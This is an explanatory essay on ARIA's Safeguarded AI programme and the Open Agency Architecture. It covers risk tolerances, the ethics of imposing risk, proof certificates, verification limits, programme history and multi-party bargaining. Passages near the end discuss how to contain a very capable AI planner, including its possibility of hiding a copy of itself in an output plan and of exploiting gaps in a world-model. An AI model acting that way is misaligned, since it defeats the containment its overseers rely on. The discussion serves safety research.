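ARIA has described its aim as safety guarantees of the kind people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. Because risks add up, aviation regulators set a limit on the total risk and divide it among the possible failures. Historically, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted system failures in new designs to cause no more accidents than that, or one per ten million flight hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, so they allowed each one a probability of one in a billion per flight hour.

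The OAA could do something similar by setting a yearly limit on the probability of a violation across all its plans. A limit of one in 10,000 would allow about two in a million for each weekly plan. But aviation regulators could start from a record of real accidents, and no comparable record exists for AI systems that run large parts of the world.

The 2001 guidance from the UK's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, treats a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those figures, whoever creates the risk has to keep reducing it until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

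Limits on each person's risk don't distinguish between a thousand separate accidents that kill one person each and one accident that kills a thousand. The societal risk curve does, and in its 2024 call for proposals ARIA expressed interest in adapting it to high-stakes AI. Engineers usually draw it as an F-N curve, which shows the frequency F of accidents that kill at least N people, for each value of N. A regulator can draw a limit on the same diagram and require a plan's curve to stay below it everywhere.

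The Health and Safety Executive's guidance gives one point on such a limit: an accident that kills 50 or more people should happen less than once in 5,000 years. Extending the limit to an event that kills eight billion people requires choosing a slope. If an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare, the limit for human extinction is about one in 800 billion per year. If it must be a hundred times as rare, the limit is about one in 10²⁰. No existing world-model is accurate enough to certify either figure. The slope also reflects how much worse people consider one great disaster than many small ones, which accident statistics can't settle.

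ARIA has not settled this question either. The May 2026 version of its programme thesis, by the programme's current director, Nora Ammann, still includes an upper bound on harm relative to doing nothing, but doesn't give a number. Ammann treats the acceptable level of risk as a choice that the people affected must see as legitimate, which leaves the figure to deliberation among stakeholders.

### The tolerance also divides the benefits

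Stakeholders who deliberate about a tolerance will have more than safety on their minds. Let Wall have a one-in-10,000 chance of flooding Household's home and Reservoir a one-in-a-million chance. If the lottery gives Wall a probability of p, the overall chance of a violation is

p × 10⁻⁴ + (1 − p) × 10⁻⁶.

The original bargain, with p = 7/12, has a risk of about 5.9 in 100,000, so a limit of one in 10,000 doesn't affect it. A limit of one in 100,000 caps p at 1/11. The solver then sets p to 1/11, because the product of the parties' gains keeps rising until p reaches 7/12. If this stricter limit applies to the plan that the lottery draws, rather than to the lottery as a whole, Wall is excluded.

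| Limit on the risk to Household | Chance of Wall | Port | Farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000, for the lottery or the plan drawn | 0.58 | 5.5 | 3.67 |
| 1 in 100,000, for the lottery | 0.09 | 2.55 | 5.64 |
| 1 in 100,000, for the plan drawn | 0 | 2 | 6 |

Tightening the limit reduces Port's gain by more than half and benefits Farms, though both plans are as safe as before. Farms therefore has a reason to demand a strict limit even if it cares nothing about Household, and Port has a reason to call the same limit excessive. Household, the only party at risk, gains about 1 in every row.

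It seems better to apply the limit to the plan that the lottery selects, rather than to the lottery as a whole. The Barrage is certain to flood Household's land, but a lottery that selected it with a probability of one in 200,000 could still meet a limit of one in 100,000. If the public random number then selected the Barrage, Port and Farms would begin flooding the land knowing that a violation was certain.

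A fixed limit also gives nobody a reason to do better than it requires. If engineers could make Wall ten times safer at a loss of 0.01 to Port, a tolerance of one in 10,000 wouldn't require it. The bargain might still include the improvement if Household had a seat and included the danger in its own utility. A rule like the Health and Safety Executive's middle band would require the improvement whether or not Household had a seat.

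### Adding up small risks

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick asked how probable a violation of someone's rights must be before imposing the risk is itself a violation. He found it hard to imagine how the natural-rights tradition could draw that line in a principled way. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith (2006) argued that any probability threshold leads to paradoxes. In their example, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop a skier is to shoot him. The moral theory they consider permits shooting a deliberate attacker but absolutely forbids shooting an innocent person.

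Suppose the threshold is 10 per cent and each skier has an independent 6 per cent chance of being innocent. Shooting either skier alone is then acceptable, but shooting both has an 11.6 per cent chance of killing an innocent person, which is over the threshold. We could judge each shot separately, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a marksman might be able to hit both skiers with one bullet. That single shot would exceed the threshold, yet it is hard to believe that it would be wrong if killing both skiers with separate shots would be acceptable.

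A checker that applies a limit to each plan has the same weakness. If two walls each have a 6-in-100,000 chance of flooding someone, they would pass a limit of one in 10,000 as separate plans but fail it as a single project, so Port would submit them separately. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) similarly objects that ignoring improbable states makes the result depend on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, a 3-in-10,000 risk of flooding becomes four acceptable risks if the specification has separate entries for storms, leaks, earthquakes and human error.

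Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, defend thresholds by basing the duty on the objections each individual is entitled to make. On this view, the marksman may shoot both skiers because neither faces more than a 6 per cent chance of being killed while innocent.

Huemer answers that the paradox returns when several acts endanger the same person, and that limits on the risk to each person encourage spreading risk across more people. He imagines a soldier in a just war who can end it by shooting the enemy leader's brother, saving many more lives than he takes. The brother has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent non-combatant, so a 10 per cent limit forbids the shot. But the soldier could instead have a computer randomly choose and destroy one of ten cities, each with a million innocent inhabitants. Each inhabitant has only a 10 per cent chance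 of being in the chosen city, so the limit allows this.

Martin Smith's *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (2024) describes a landowner who can dump a toxic chemical in either a pond or a river. Using the pond has a one-in-a-thousand chance of harming the neighbour who shares it, while using the river has a one-in-a-million chance of harming each of a million people downstream. If the limit on each individual's risk falls between those figures, it allows the river and rules out the pond. Yet the chance that somebody is harmed is about 63 per cent with the river and 0.1 per cent with the pond.

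A limit on the total risk would deal with the river and the cities, but Huemer's example of criminal trials shows that a strict limit would forbid nearly any criminal justice system in a large society. Even if courts convict only when the chance of innocence is tiny, millions of trials will almost certainly lead to the punishment of some innocent people. The sample specification has the same problem with any plan on a national scale. If 50 million people receive a vaccine with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal reaction, somebody will almost certainly die of it, and the plan will fail the specification even if it saves 100,000 lives.

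The OAA would probably need both a limit on the risk to each person and an F-N curve for society. The curve could allow isolated deaths at a low rate, which would leave room for courts and vaccines, but set a very low limit on the probability of destroying a city. A yearly limit on the total risk from all plans would also stop Port from splitting up its project to get around the limits.

Huemer also objects to budgets because whether an act is acceptable would depend on what other people had already done, so one jury might need stronger proof than another merely because of earlier trials. This is absurd for juries but less so for a central checker, which has to ration something in any case. A budget would still need a reserve, or Port could use up the year's allowance in spring and leave none for an emergency evacuation in autumn.

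Some philosophers avoid a fixed threshold by limiting how much good results can count. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saving any number of lives is worth at most 100, and killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. Killing an innocent person with certainty is then never justified, but a risk of up to 10 per cent can be, if it saves enough people. Huemer would give up absolute prohibitions. If a violation has a finite weight W, a probability p of a violation has the weight p × W.

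Either approach would turn the boundary constraint into a penalty that benefits can outweigh, at least when the risk is small. ARIA's original thesis included such weighing in the decision to deploy a system: stakeholders would use the proven limits on risk to make sure that the system's expected benefits exceeded its risks. If they weigh only plans that have already passed the hard limit, the weighing can only make the system more cautious.

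### Consent to risk

McCarthy begins *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* by observing that people need consent to impose some risks on others but not to impose other risks. The size of the risk doesn't fully explain the difference. In one of Martin Smith's examples, somebody chooses at random from 100,000 revolvers, only one of which contains a bullet, spins the cylinder and fires at a sleeping neighbour. The chance of death is below one in 500,000, but anyone would be justified in using force to stop them. Making toast also has a tiny chance of starting a fire that kills the neighbour, but nobody needs the neighbour's permission to do it.

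According to Smith, McCarthy himself holds that every risk infringes a right but that good enough reasons can justify the infringement. Smith replies that this weakens rights, because wanting toast would be enough to override one. He thinks there are two kinds of risk, one based on probability and the other on what normally happens.

A numerical tolerance does not distinguish the revolver from the toaster. This is a worse fault in a planner than in a person, because a planner that optimises will accept any risk within its limit for the slightest gain. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a condition that would help, which is that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it is "part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage". Household gains 1 from either flood defence, so the additional danger from Wall brings it no benefit. To meet Hansson's condition,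 Port would probably have to give Household something in return.

A waiver would let them arrange this. For example, the limit on the lottery could start at one in 100,000, and Household could raise it to one in 10,000 for its own home. If Household would lose 1,000 units if it lost its home, the extra risk is an expected loss of about 0.05, while Port gains 2.95, more than enough to compensate Household. However, Farms loses 1.97 when the limit rises, so it has a reason to pay Household to refuse. Household could then use a constraint meant to protect its home to sell its influence over the bargain, and the danger to the home would hardly affect the price.

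Consenting to a risk is also not quite the same as consenting to the harm. If Household accepts a small chance of a flood and the wall then fails, it may still have a claim on Port. McCarthy notes that people who impose a risk sometimes have a duty to compensate those it harms, so the waiver should settle in advance whether Port would owe compensation. Household also needs to know how large the risk is. When engineers can give only a range, the offer should state the highest figure, because the checker uses that figure.

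Most people who face a risk will never receive an individual offer, so someone else has to decide how cautious to be on their behalf. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a government that can either reduce air pollution, which would add six months to the average life, or prevent fatal traffic accidents, which would add three. People who strongly dislike the risk of a sudden early death might still prefer fewer accidents. Lara Buchak argues that the decision should reflect the attitudes of the people it affects, while Luc Bovens thinks it reasonable to be more cautious for others than they would be for themselves. The OAA could do both by using Household's own attitude to risk in the bargain and a stricter one in the boundary constraint.

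### Checking each action

A limit that a plan meets in the world-model offers little protection once events depart from the model. Dalrymple therefore included the option of checking actions while the system runs. If an action fails the check, the system switches to a backup policy that performs the task less well but has stronger safety guarantees. The check may rely on estimated bounds on the probability of harm, so it must allow cautiously for uncertainty about which model of the world is correct.

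Bayesian updating provides one. The system gives a starting weight to each of several theories of how the world works, and updates the weights as events unfold. If the true theory starts with a weight of 10 per cent, there is at most a 1 per cent chance that bad luck will ever push its weight below 0.1 per cent, a hundredth of where it started. The check can therefore consider every theory that still has at least 0.1 per cent of the weight, find the one that gives the action the highest probability of harm, and block the action if that probability is above the tolerance. Nobody needs to know which theory is true, and the method works for any harm with a yes-or-no definition, such as a violation score below −θ.

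The method is very cautious. If a theory with 0.2 per cent of the weight gives an action a 50 per cent chance of flooding Household, the check blocks the action, although that theory adds only 0.1 percentage points to the average estimate. Even so, the method doesn't guarantee that the risk stays within a tolerance of one in 10,000, because there is a 1 per cent chance that the true theory has dropped out of consideration. Reducing that chance to one in 10,000 means considering every theory with at least 0.001 per cent of the weight. So many unlikely theories could then block an action that the backup policy might run most of the time. The guarantee also fails if the true theory was never on the list.

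## Can compliance with boundary constraints be verified in the real world?

A tolerance protects Household only if somebody can show that a plan stays within it. Someone has to find a proof, a program has to check it, and the world-model has to be accurate enough for the theorem to apply to real people and real water. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, but even a correct proof doesn't protect Household if the world-model is too inaccurate.

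Engineers who write safety cases separate the tasks in a similar way. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes separate questions about whether the proofs are sound, whether the tools are fit for the job, and whether the verified model matches the system people actually built.

Checking is the best understood of these tasks. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple wanted a small, trusted checker that would itself come with a proof of correctness. He pointed out that people can verify this checker by hand in a proof assistant such as Lean, which avoids an endless series of checkers. People who receive a certificate also need to know that it describes the system in front of them and not a slightly different one. Ammann lists this among the problems Safeguarded AI still has to solve.

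### A certificate for a pump

Suppose a pump drains the basin behind Port's sea wall. The water starts at level 1. At level 0 the job is finished, and at level 4 the water floods Household's home. Each hour, the water falls one level with probability 0.9 and rises one level with probability 0.1.

One kind of certificate that Dalrymple mentions is a reach-avoid supermartingale. It gives every state a number, which we can think of as a danger rating, chosen so that the rating falls on average at every step. These ratings work for the pump:

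| Water level | Danger rating | Average rating an hour later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (finished) | 0.125 | – |
| 1 (start) | 1 | 0.9125 |
| 2 | 8 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 64 | 58.4 |
| 4 (flood) | 512 | – |

At level 1, for example, the average an hour later is 0.9 × 0.125 + 0.1 × 8 = 0.9125. The checker confirms that:

1. no rating is negative;
2. the starting state has a rating of at most 1;
3. every flooded state has a rating of at least 512;
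4. from every level in between, the average rating falls by at least some fixed amount, which here is 0.0875.

The average rating starts at 1 and never rises. The chance of a flood is therefore at most 1 in 512, or about 0.195 per cent, because with any higher chance, floods alone would push the average above 1. The water also can't stay between levels 1 and 3 forever, because a rating that keeps falling by 0.0875 on average would eventually drop below zero. In general, if the forbidden states have ratings of at least 1/ε, the plan has a probability of at least 1 − ε of reaching its goal without entering one.

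The exact chance of a flood is 1 in 820, so the certificate overstates it somewhat. A worse certificate can overstate it a lot. The ratings 1/3, 1, 3, 9 and 27, with 27 as the forbidden rating instead of 512, also pass the test, but they prove only that the risk is at most 1 in 27. With a tolerance of 0.2 per cent, the checker would accept the plan with the first certificate and reject it with the second, although the pump is the same.

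Suppose the engineers measured the pump badly, and the water really rises with probability 0.12. The true risk is then about 0.22 per cent, which is more than the certificate allows. The proof is still valid, but it assumes the wrong probability. If the credal set had run from 0.10 to 0.12, the checker would have rejected the certificate, because at 0.12 the average rating after an hour at level 1 is 1.07.

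Real water moves continuously rather than in four steps. When a system can be in infinitely many states, developers can train a neural network to produce the ratings. The checker then has to show that the conditions hold everywhere, including between the tested points. If it finds a point where they fail, the search for a better certificate uses that point.

### Dividing the world into cells

Another method simplifies the model before proving anything about it. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and the chosen action. An interval abstraction replaces an MDP with infinitely many states by one with a limited number of cells:

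1. Divide the possible water levels into cells, perhaps ten centimetres high.
2. For each cell and action, find the lowest and highest probability of moving to every other cell. If the chance of rising into the next cell is 4 per cent from the bottom of a cell and 10 per cent from the top, record the interval from 4 to 10 per cent.
3. Give the flooded cells a risk of 1, and work backwards from the deadline. At each step, assume the worst probabilities that the intervals permit.
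4. Compare the resulting risk for the starting cell with the tolerance.

The result can't be too low, because the true probabilities always lie inside the intervals, but it can be far too high, because the calculation may assume the water is at the top of its cell every hour. Smaller cells reduce this overestimate, but there are soon too many of them. With ten slices for each variable, a model with three variables has 1,000 cells and a model with ten has 10 billion.

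For this reason, a commenter under Dalrymple's list doubted that model-checking was feasible even in principle. The commenter argued that the checker would either run out of time before examining every state or depend on how well somebody had chosen the cells. Dalrymple replied that a computer can produce sound bounds in finite time even for a model with infinitely many states. The bounds might be too loose to justify the plan, but then nobody would release it. He did not expect existing methods to scale well, but he hoped that powerful AI heuristics would find certificates combining several kinds of argument.

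Both methods could in principle handle boundaries. Because the violation score depends on a whole trajectory, the model would need an extra variable to record the lowest score so far, and any state where that variable is below −θ would be forbidden. However, while a gauge can measure the water, the score compares two predictive models of the family living beside it, so a certificate for Household's boundary could be no more reliable than those models.

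### What people have verified

The best-verified boundaries today separate computer programs. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can reach. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that its original version, 8,700 lines of C code, behaved as specified. A programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, later put seL4 and other verified components into real vehicles. According to Ammann, these components withstood sustained attacks by security testers, including on a manned helicopter.

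In August 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company that extends the seL4 proofs, finished proving that on 64-bit Arm processors the kernel prevents programs from learning information without authorisation. It had already proved integrity, which means that the kernel prevents unauthorised changes. These two properties are closely related to Critch's exfiltration and infiltration. Both proofs assume, among other things, that the hardware works as specified.

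Programs are much easier to separate than people. The kernel's designers built it so that communication must pass through it, and developers specify which program may talk to which. Even so, the proof about information leaks used to require a fixed timetable, so developers had to decide in advance how much processor time each group of programs would receive for as long as the system ran. In June 2026, Proofcraft delivered a verified version of the kernel that can switch between several timetables.

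Kolly and Segerie report that the best methods could verify neural networks with about a hundred neurons in 2017 and about a million in 2022. The improvement came from branch-and-bound, which splits a problem into cases and discards any case whose worst possible result is already acceptable.

Those figures are now out of date, and the number of neurons was never a good measure of progress towards the OAA. Researchers in this field often ask whether a small change to an image can change the label a network gives it, but proving that a controller is safe for a week requires a model of everything the controller affects, as well as the network. When Kolly and Segerie wrote in 2023, model-checking for agents trained by reinforcement learning worked only in simple environments. That year, Đorđe Žikelić and colleagues combined several policies and certified the combination with reach-avoid supermartingales.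 They tested the method in a simulation of nine rooms.

AI is visibly extending what people can verify in software. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* describes how Aristotle, an AI agent from Harmonic, fixed bugs in a C library for arithmetic with very large numbers and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original. This result is useful, but the specification was unusually easy to write because the old program already defined the right answers.

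### When proofs become cheap

AI has changed the first of the three tasks most. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that solves problems at the level of an international mathematics olympiad. It writes its proofs in Lean, so software can check every step. Dalrymple's hope for powerful AI heuristics looks much more reasonable than it did in 2023.

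*AI Security Priorities* (2026) predicts that coding agents will make verification practical for many parts of computer infrastructure where it used to take too much work, though it acknowledges that proofs can't remove every risk. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (May 2026) still described verification as rare in production systems.

A mathematical conjecture is also easier to formalize than a safety requirement for a flood plan. Mathematicians usually agree on what a conjecture means, so they can check whether the statement in Lean matches it. No such formal statement exists for "this plan violates nobody's boundary", and writing one would require describing the river, the pump and the people. Even a better search won't find certificates for some plans, because the plans are unsafe or the model leaves too much unspecified.

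The difficulty has therefore shifted largely to the model and the specification, although finding certificates for very large systems may still be hard. Ammann expects the same shift. She writes that as AI systems do more of the proving, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and assumptions, so people have to understand those especially well.

AI can also help write the model. Kolly and Segerie describe a plan to extract scientific knowledge from two million papers and have people verify the resulting model line by line. But using AI to draft the model doesn't make people read it faster. If AI agents draft a million lines, a reviewer who reads 200 an hour would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years, to check them. Safeguarded AI is funding work on tools that would direct reviewers to hidden assumptions and odd cases, which should help if the tools find the right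 ones.

Gaps in the model become more dangerous as planners improve. Suppose the model of the pump leaves out power cuts. A planner minimizing cost will remove the backup generator, and the certificate will still be valid, because in the model the pump runs just as well without it.

### Can a model be good enough?

Andrew Dickson made this gap between model and world his main objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that proofs give strong guarantees about systems of symbols but can't by themselves establish anything certain about the physical world. He thought the AI threats that worry people most were too complex to model well enough, and that engineers usually can't measure the starting conditions precisely enough. He also doubted that advances in AI would solve these problems in time.

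Dalrymple once criticised the computer scientist Stuart Russell on similar grounds, arguing that a model of the world is not the world itself. By the time he proposed the OAA, he had come to think that people could plausibly make good enough models. For the sea wall, engineers need to know only a height that waves will almost never exceed, not the height of every wave. Kolly and Segerie add that the model could leave out physics below the level of quantum chemistry, since a cautious plan would avoid experiments that the model doesn't cover. A monitor could also compare new observations with the model while the plan runs, and warn people when the two stop matching.

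These replies are convincing for a wall or a power grid, but less so for a constraint that protects everyone from every kind of violation. The model for such a constraint has to cover whatever people might do, and the more it covers, the fewer useful plans anyone can prove safe. Dickson's point about AI arriving too late has become less convincing over time, at least for the proofs themselves.

In a review of Kolly and Segerie's explainer, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed a more concrete test, a very efficient robot factory designed by a superhuman AI. He thought it implausible that anyone could build and run such a factory and prove it safe by Dalrymple's method, but he considered this close to the minimum needed for such AI systems to be useful. He also asked whether the approach could cover robots that do household chores, or software that people run on their own computers.

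Greenblatt and Dalrymple also disagreed about cost. Dalrymple thought the world-model would be one of humanity's most significant scientific projects but would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. Greenblatt thought it very implausible that a good enough simulation would be that easy. He wanted the programme to build minimal prototypes to test its most doubtful assumptions, and to try them early because he expected them to fail.

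Dalrymple preferred to begin with the mathematical framework for joining world-models together, which he considered the hard part. This order is defensible because a prototype built in the wrong language may reveal little about the full system, but it postpones the evidence that would persuade a sceptic. Greenblatt said that Dalrymple often had more specific proposals in person than the explainer contained, but that they didn't change Greenblatt's mind very much.

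One of the explainer's authors came to share the complaint about prototypes. The original roadmap included an "infra-Bayesian Super Mario", a toy game world that would use credal sets. In a review written about two years into the project, the author found no sign of it and called the lack of prototypes the main reason for not recommending such approaches to policymakers. A commenter who had studied infra-Bayesianism for half a year with Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop the theory, said neither of them could guess what "infra-Bayesian Super Mario" meant. Another commenter later pointed out that an ARIA funding call had asked for a version of the gatekeeper in a video game.

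Nate Soares, an alignment researcher, worried that finding a policy capable enough to do something important in the world may amount to building and aligning a general AI, which is the problem that the OAA was supposed to avoid. A system that can find such a policy will also tend to exploit any weakness in the theorem.

Dalrymple accepted that one part of the architecture would include a very capable system. He said formal specifications and model-checking would direct it towards the right objective, while the rest of the design kept it contained. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, he proposed verifying the software that isolates the system, controlling access to the machines, and limiting the complexity of any plan it outputs so that it could not hide a copy of itself in the plan.

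This reduces the danger, because the dangerous system produces a plan and a proof and never acts directly. It doesn't remove Soares's worry, because the better the search becomes, the more the outcome depends on the people guarding the data centre and on the model having no important gaps.

### What ARIA's programme has done

ARIA gave Safeguarded AI £59 million and divided the original programme into tools, machine learning and applications. The theory part of the tools strand supported 22 projects, mostly on mathematical languages for models and specifications. At least one deals directly with certificates: Mirco Giacobbe's project on supermartingales for rules about how events unfold over time. A September 2026 copy of ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least seven of the 22 as closed, including Kosoy's, and Giacobbe's as still active.

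The applications strand came closest to testing Greenblatt's challenge. ARIA wanted to demonstrate AI with quantitative safety guarantees in areas such as energy, transport, telecommunications and healthcare. Innovate UK Business Connect advertised £5.4 million for a first phase. Nine teams were taking part by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

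One team worked on supply chains for medicines. According to ARIA, the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified the most promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test them. This is sensible groundwork, but still far from an AI system running a supply chain under a proven limit on harm.

ARIA had set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine-learning side, and paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals. It cancelled the strand in November 2025, shortly before applications closed, and moved the money to the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he would more likely than not have selected nobody. Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought many of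 the abilities he had planned to pay for would soon arrive anyway.

ARIA then changed the applications strand as well, dropping the planned second phase for physical systems. It let the existing projects run to their scheduled end and considered extending a few. The original aim had been to show that people could deploy AI through a gatekeeper far more safely than through a general chat service. But a gatekeeper can't contain a system that anyone can use without it, and ARIA concluded that events had falsified the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

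Ammann's May 2026 thesis also gives a political reason, that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient. Its first target is cybersecurity, where the need is urgent and AI may greatly reduce the cost of proofs. Energy, transport and medical devices may follow, and ARIA may open another call for applications in 2027, when the programme is due to end. Dalrymple is now the programme's technical advisor.

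ARIA is backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA also has a rolling call for more teams, who would work in eight-week cycles to prove security properties under stated assumptions about what an attacker can do. According to Innovate UK Business Connect, a central team of testers would then attack each verified system. These attacks can reveal wrong assumptions that a proof would not expose.

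In 2023, Dalrymple gave his approach about a 30 per cent chance of working in time. The explainer's author later reviewed the project and was more pessimistic, judging that it was "probably not going to happen in time". The reviewer praised Dalrymple for raising money and building a coalition, and still considered the plan the only one that might let a very powerful AI end the acute risk period.

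No funded project is known to have specified the boundary of a person or an institution. None of the 22 theory projects mentions such a boundary in its title, and the May 2026 thesis discusses acceptable risks and stakeholders' preferences without defining one. The cybersecurity projects may well produce verified boundaries, but these would separate programs and AI agents from the systems around them. To protect Household's home in the same way, somebody would still have to write down what counts as getting in.

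## Could a bargain on this scale be carried out?

The flood-defence bargain has three parties and a handful of plans. A bargain over a very powerful AI system might have 193 states as parties, and the solver would have to search through plans that nobody has thought of yet. The calculation is more manageable than it looks. The harder problems are deciding who the parties are, finding out what they want, and getting them to tell the truth about it.

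### Computing the bargain

Suppose developers train a policy for every weighting of the parties' goals in steps of a tenth, for example 0.5 for Port, 0.3 for Farms and 0.2 for Household. With n parties, the number of weightings is

(n + 9)! / (10! × (n − 1)!).

That means 66 training runs for three parties, 92,378 for ten and about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ for 193 states. If each run took an hour, a million computers would need nearly three million years. The results would also be poor. Ten tenths can be shared among at most ten states, so every run would leave out at least 183.

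Fortunately, the solver can find the Nash solution without trying every weighting. Maximising the product of the gains is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms,

log(u₁ − d₁) + log(u₂ − d₂) + … + log(uₙ − dₙ).

This sum is concave, which means that each extra unit adds less the more a party already has. Lotteries make the set of possible results convex, because the parties can mix any two results. A concave function on a convex set has no false peaks, so the solver can start anywhere and keep improving. It needs only a planner that can find the best policy for whatever weighting it receives:

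1. Start with any lottery that gives every party a gain.
2. Give each party a weight of 1 divided by its current gain, so that those with the least count most.
3. Ask the planner for the policy with the highest weighted total.
4. Shift some probability towards that policy and repeat.

Suppose the solver starts by tossing a coin between Wall and Reservoir. Port, Farms and Household then expect 5, 4 and 1, so their weights are 1/5, 1/4 and 1. The coin toss itself has a weighted total of 3, Wall has 3.1 and Reservoir has 2.9, so the solver makes Wall more likely. When Wall's probability reaches 7/12, both plans score exactly 3 and the solver stops. The scores also show how close it is to finishing. Since no plan beat the coin toss by more than 0.1, no lottery can have a product more than about 11 per cent higher. (The best is less than 1 per cent higher.)

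With this method, the number of runs grows far more slowly as parties join. The final lottery also never needs more policies than there are parties, so 193 policies would be enough for 193 states. The boundary constraint adds no difficulty as long as the solver mixes only certified policies. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds a similar simplification for training AI models. Under its assumptions, maximising social welfare becomes a linear optimisation problem over a convex set, even though a model has a vast number of parameters.

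By 2023, Dalrymple had written code for the two-party case, with the random dictator as the disagreement point. In October 2024, ARIA was still looking for more general methods, and its call for proposals asked for ways to find a policy that implements the bargaining solution "in a reasonable number of iterations".

Most of the computational difficulty is in the third step. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) points out that some problems of optimal planning under uncertainty cannot be solved by any algorithm, and that others can take exponentially long. This is a serious objection to any system that has to find the best plan for humanity. The OAA can use a plan that is good but not optimal, provided it passes the safety check. But if the planner misses the best policy for a weighting, the solver may stop early and wrongly report that nothing better exists.

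### Who has a seat, and with what weight?

The solver takes the parties and their bargaining power as given. Kolly and Segerie also leave open how to represent each stakeholder and how to evaluate its gains and losses in every scenario.

The bargaining weights can affect the outcome more than anything the parties say. Suppose 193 states divide a resource, and each values it in proportion to its share. If all have equal bargaining power, Nash's rule gives each of them 1/193. A state with 10,000 people then gets as much as one with 1.4 billion, or 140,000 times as much per person. If bargaining power is proportional to population, every person's share is the same and the large state gets about 17.5 per cent, but a small state with nuclear weapons might well refuse those terms.

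People could bypass states and choose representatives directly. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) discusses several ways to do this, including random selection as in a citizens' assembly, elections with proportional representation, and systems that let people delegate their say to someone else. It suggests dedicated representatives for small children and animals. AI developers have mostly taken a cruder approach and recruited their evaluators through online work platforms.

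Random selection works well for large groups. But if organisers pick 1,000 people from the world's eight billion, the chance of including anyone from the state with 10,000 people is about 1 in 800. They could reserve places for small groups, but somebody would have to decide which groups qualify.

The same choice arises for the boundary constraint. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that researchers report who defines a safety constraint and whether it suppresses some populations more than others. It adds that in high-stakes settings the constraint may need public or institutional justification, just as the rule for combining preferences does. An assembly good enough to choose the plan might therefore also be needed earlier, when people write the specification.

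### Putting numbers on the future

Once the parties have seats, the solver needs their utilities. Economists often measure these by asking about gambles. An interviewer might offer Farms a choice between Wall for certain and a lottery that gives it Reservoir with probability q and otherwise no deal. If Farms likes both options equally when q is one third, Wall is worth a third as much to it as Reservoir, which fits the values of 2 and 6 in the example.

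Small mistakes in the answers can leave a stakeholder worse off. If Farms says one half instead of one third, the solver will treat Wall as worth 3 to Farms. The chance of Wall rises from 0.58 to 0.83, and Farms' true expected gain falls from 3.67 to 2.67. The landowners are experts on their own harvests, so they might notice the mistake. It would be much harder for them to give a reliable answer about a decade in which AI systems run most of the economy.

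People may not even have a definite answer to give when asked what they prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are often incomplete, so that someone may consider neither of two options better and yet not consider them equally good. Preferences also change. Household might dread moving today but love its new farm five years later, and the solver would need a rule for which attitude counts. If the later one counts, a planner could also search for plans that change what Household wants.

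In 2023, Dalrymple and several collaborators proposed that participants begin by naming the features of a decision they care about and adjusting the importance of each with a slider, while watching the ranking of possible outcomes change. This is a sensible way to divide a budget, where people can look at the options. For longer-term plans, it would be safer to record a range of answers. If Farms can say only that q is between one third and one half, the chance of Wall could be anywhere from 0.58 to 0.83, and the parties would know that the calculation hadn't settled the matter. Ammann's May 2026 thesis lists bargaining with partial or uncertain information about preferences as an open problem.

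### Why parties have a reason to lie

Suppose Farms knows exactly what it wants and tells the solver that Wall is worth nothing to it. Port can lie in the same way about Reservoir. The table gives the gains they would really receive:

| Who lies? | Chance of Wall | Port | Farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.58 | 5.5 | 3.67 |
| Farms | 0.33 | 4 | 4.67 |
| Port | 0.75 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Both | 0.5 | 5 | 4 |

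Each does better by lying, whatever the other does. If both lie, the damage is small, but they have no reason to stop there. Port could claim that Reservoir would leave it 10 worse off than no deal, and Farms could say the same about Wall. Port would appear to need at least a 56 per cent chance of Wall, while Farms would appear to accept no more than 37.5 per cent. The solver would report that no deal is possible, although both plans would benefit everyone.

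Parties can gain by lying even when everybody knows which outcomes they prefer. When two parties divide a single good, each wants more of it, but neither can observe the other's aversion to risk. Crawford and Varian's *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (1979) showed that under Nash's rule each party does best to claim as little aversion to risk as it can, whatever the other party claims. If both can claim to be indifferent to risk, they split the good equally. In the earlier tariff example, the cautious candidate country could move the result from a third of the way towards its ideal to halfway by falsely claiming to be indifferent to risk.

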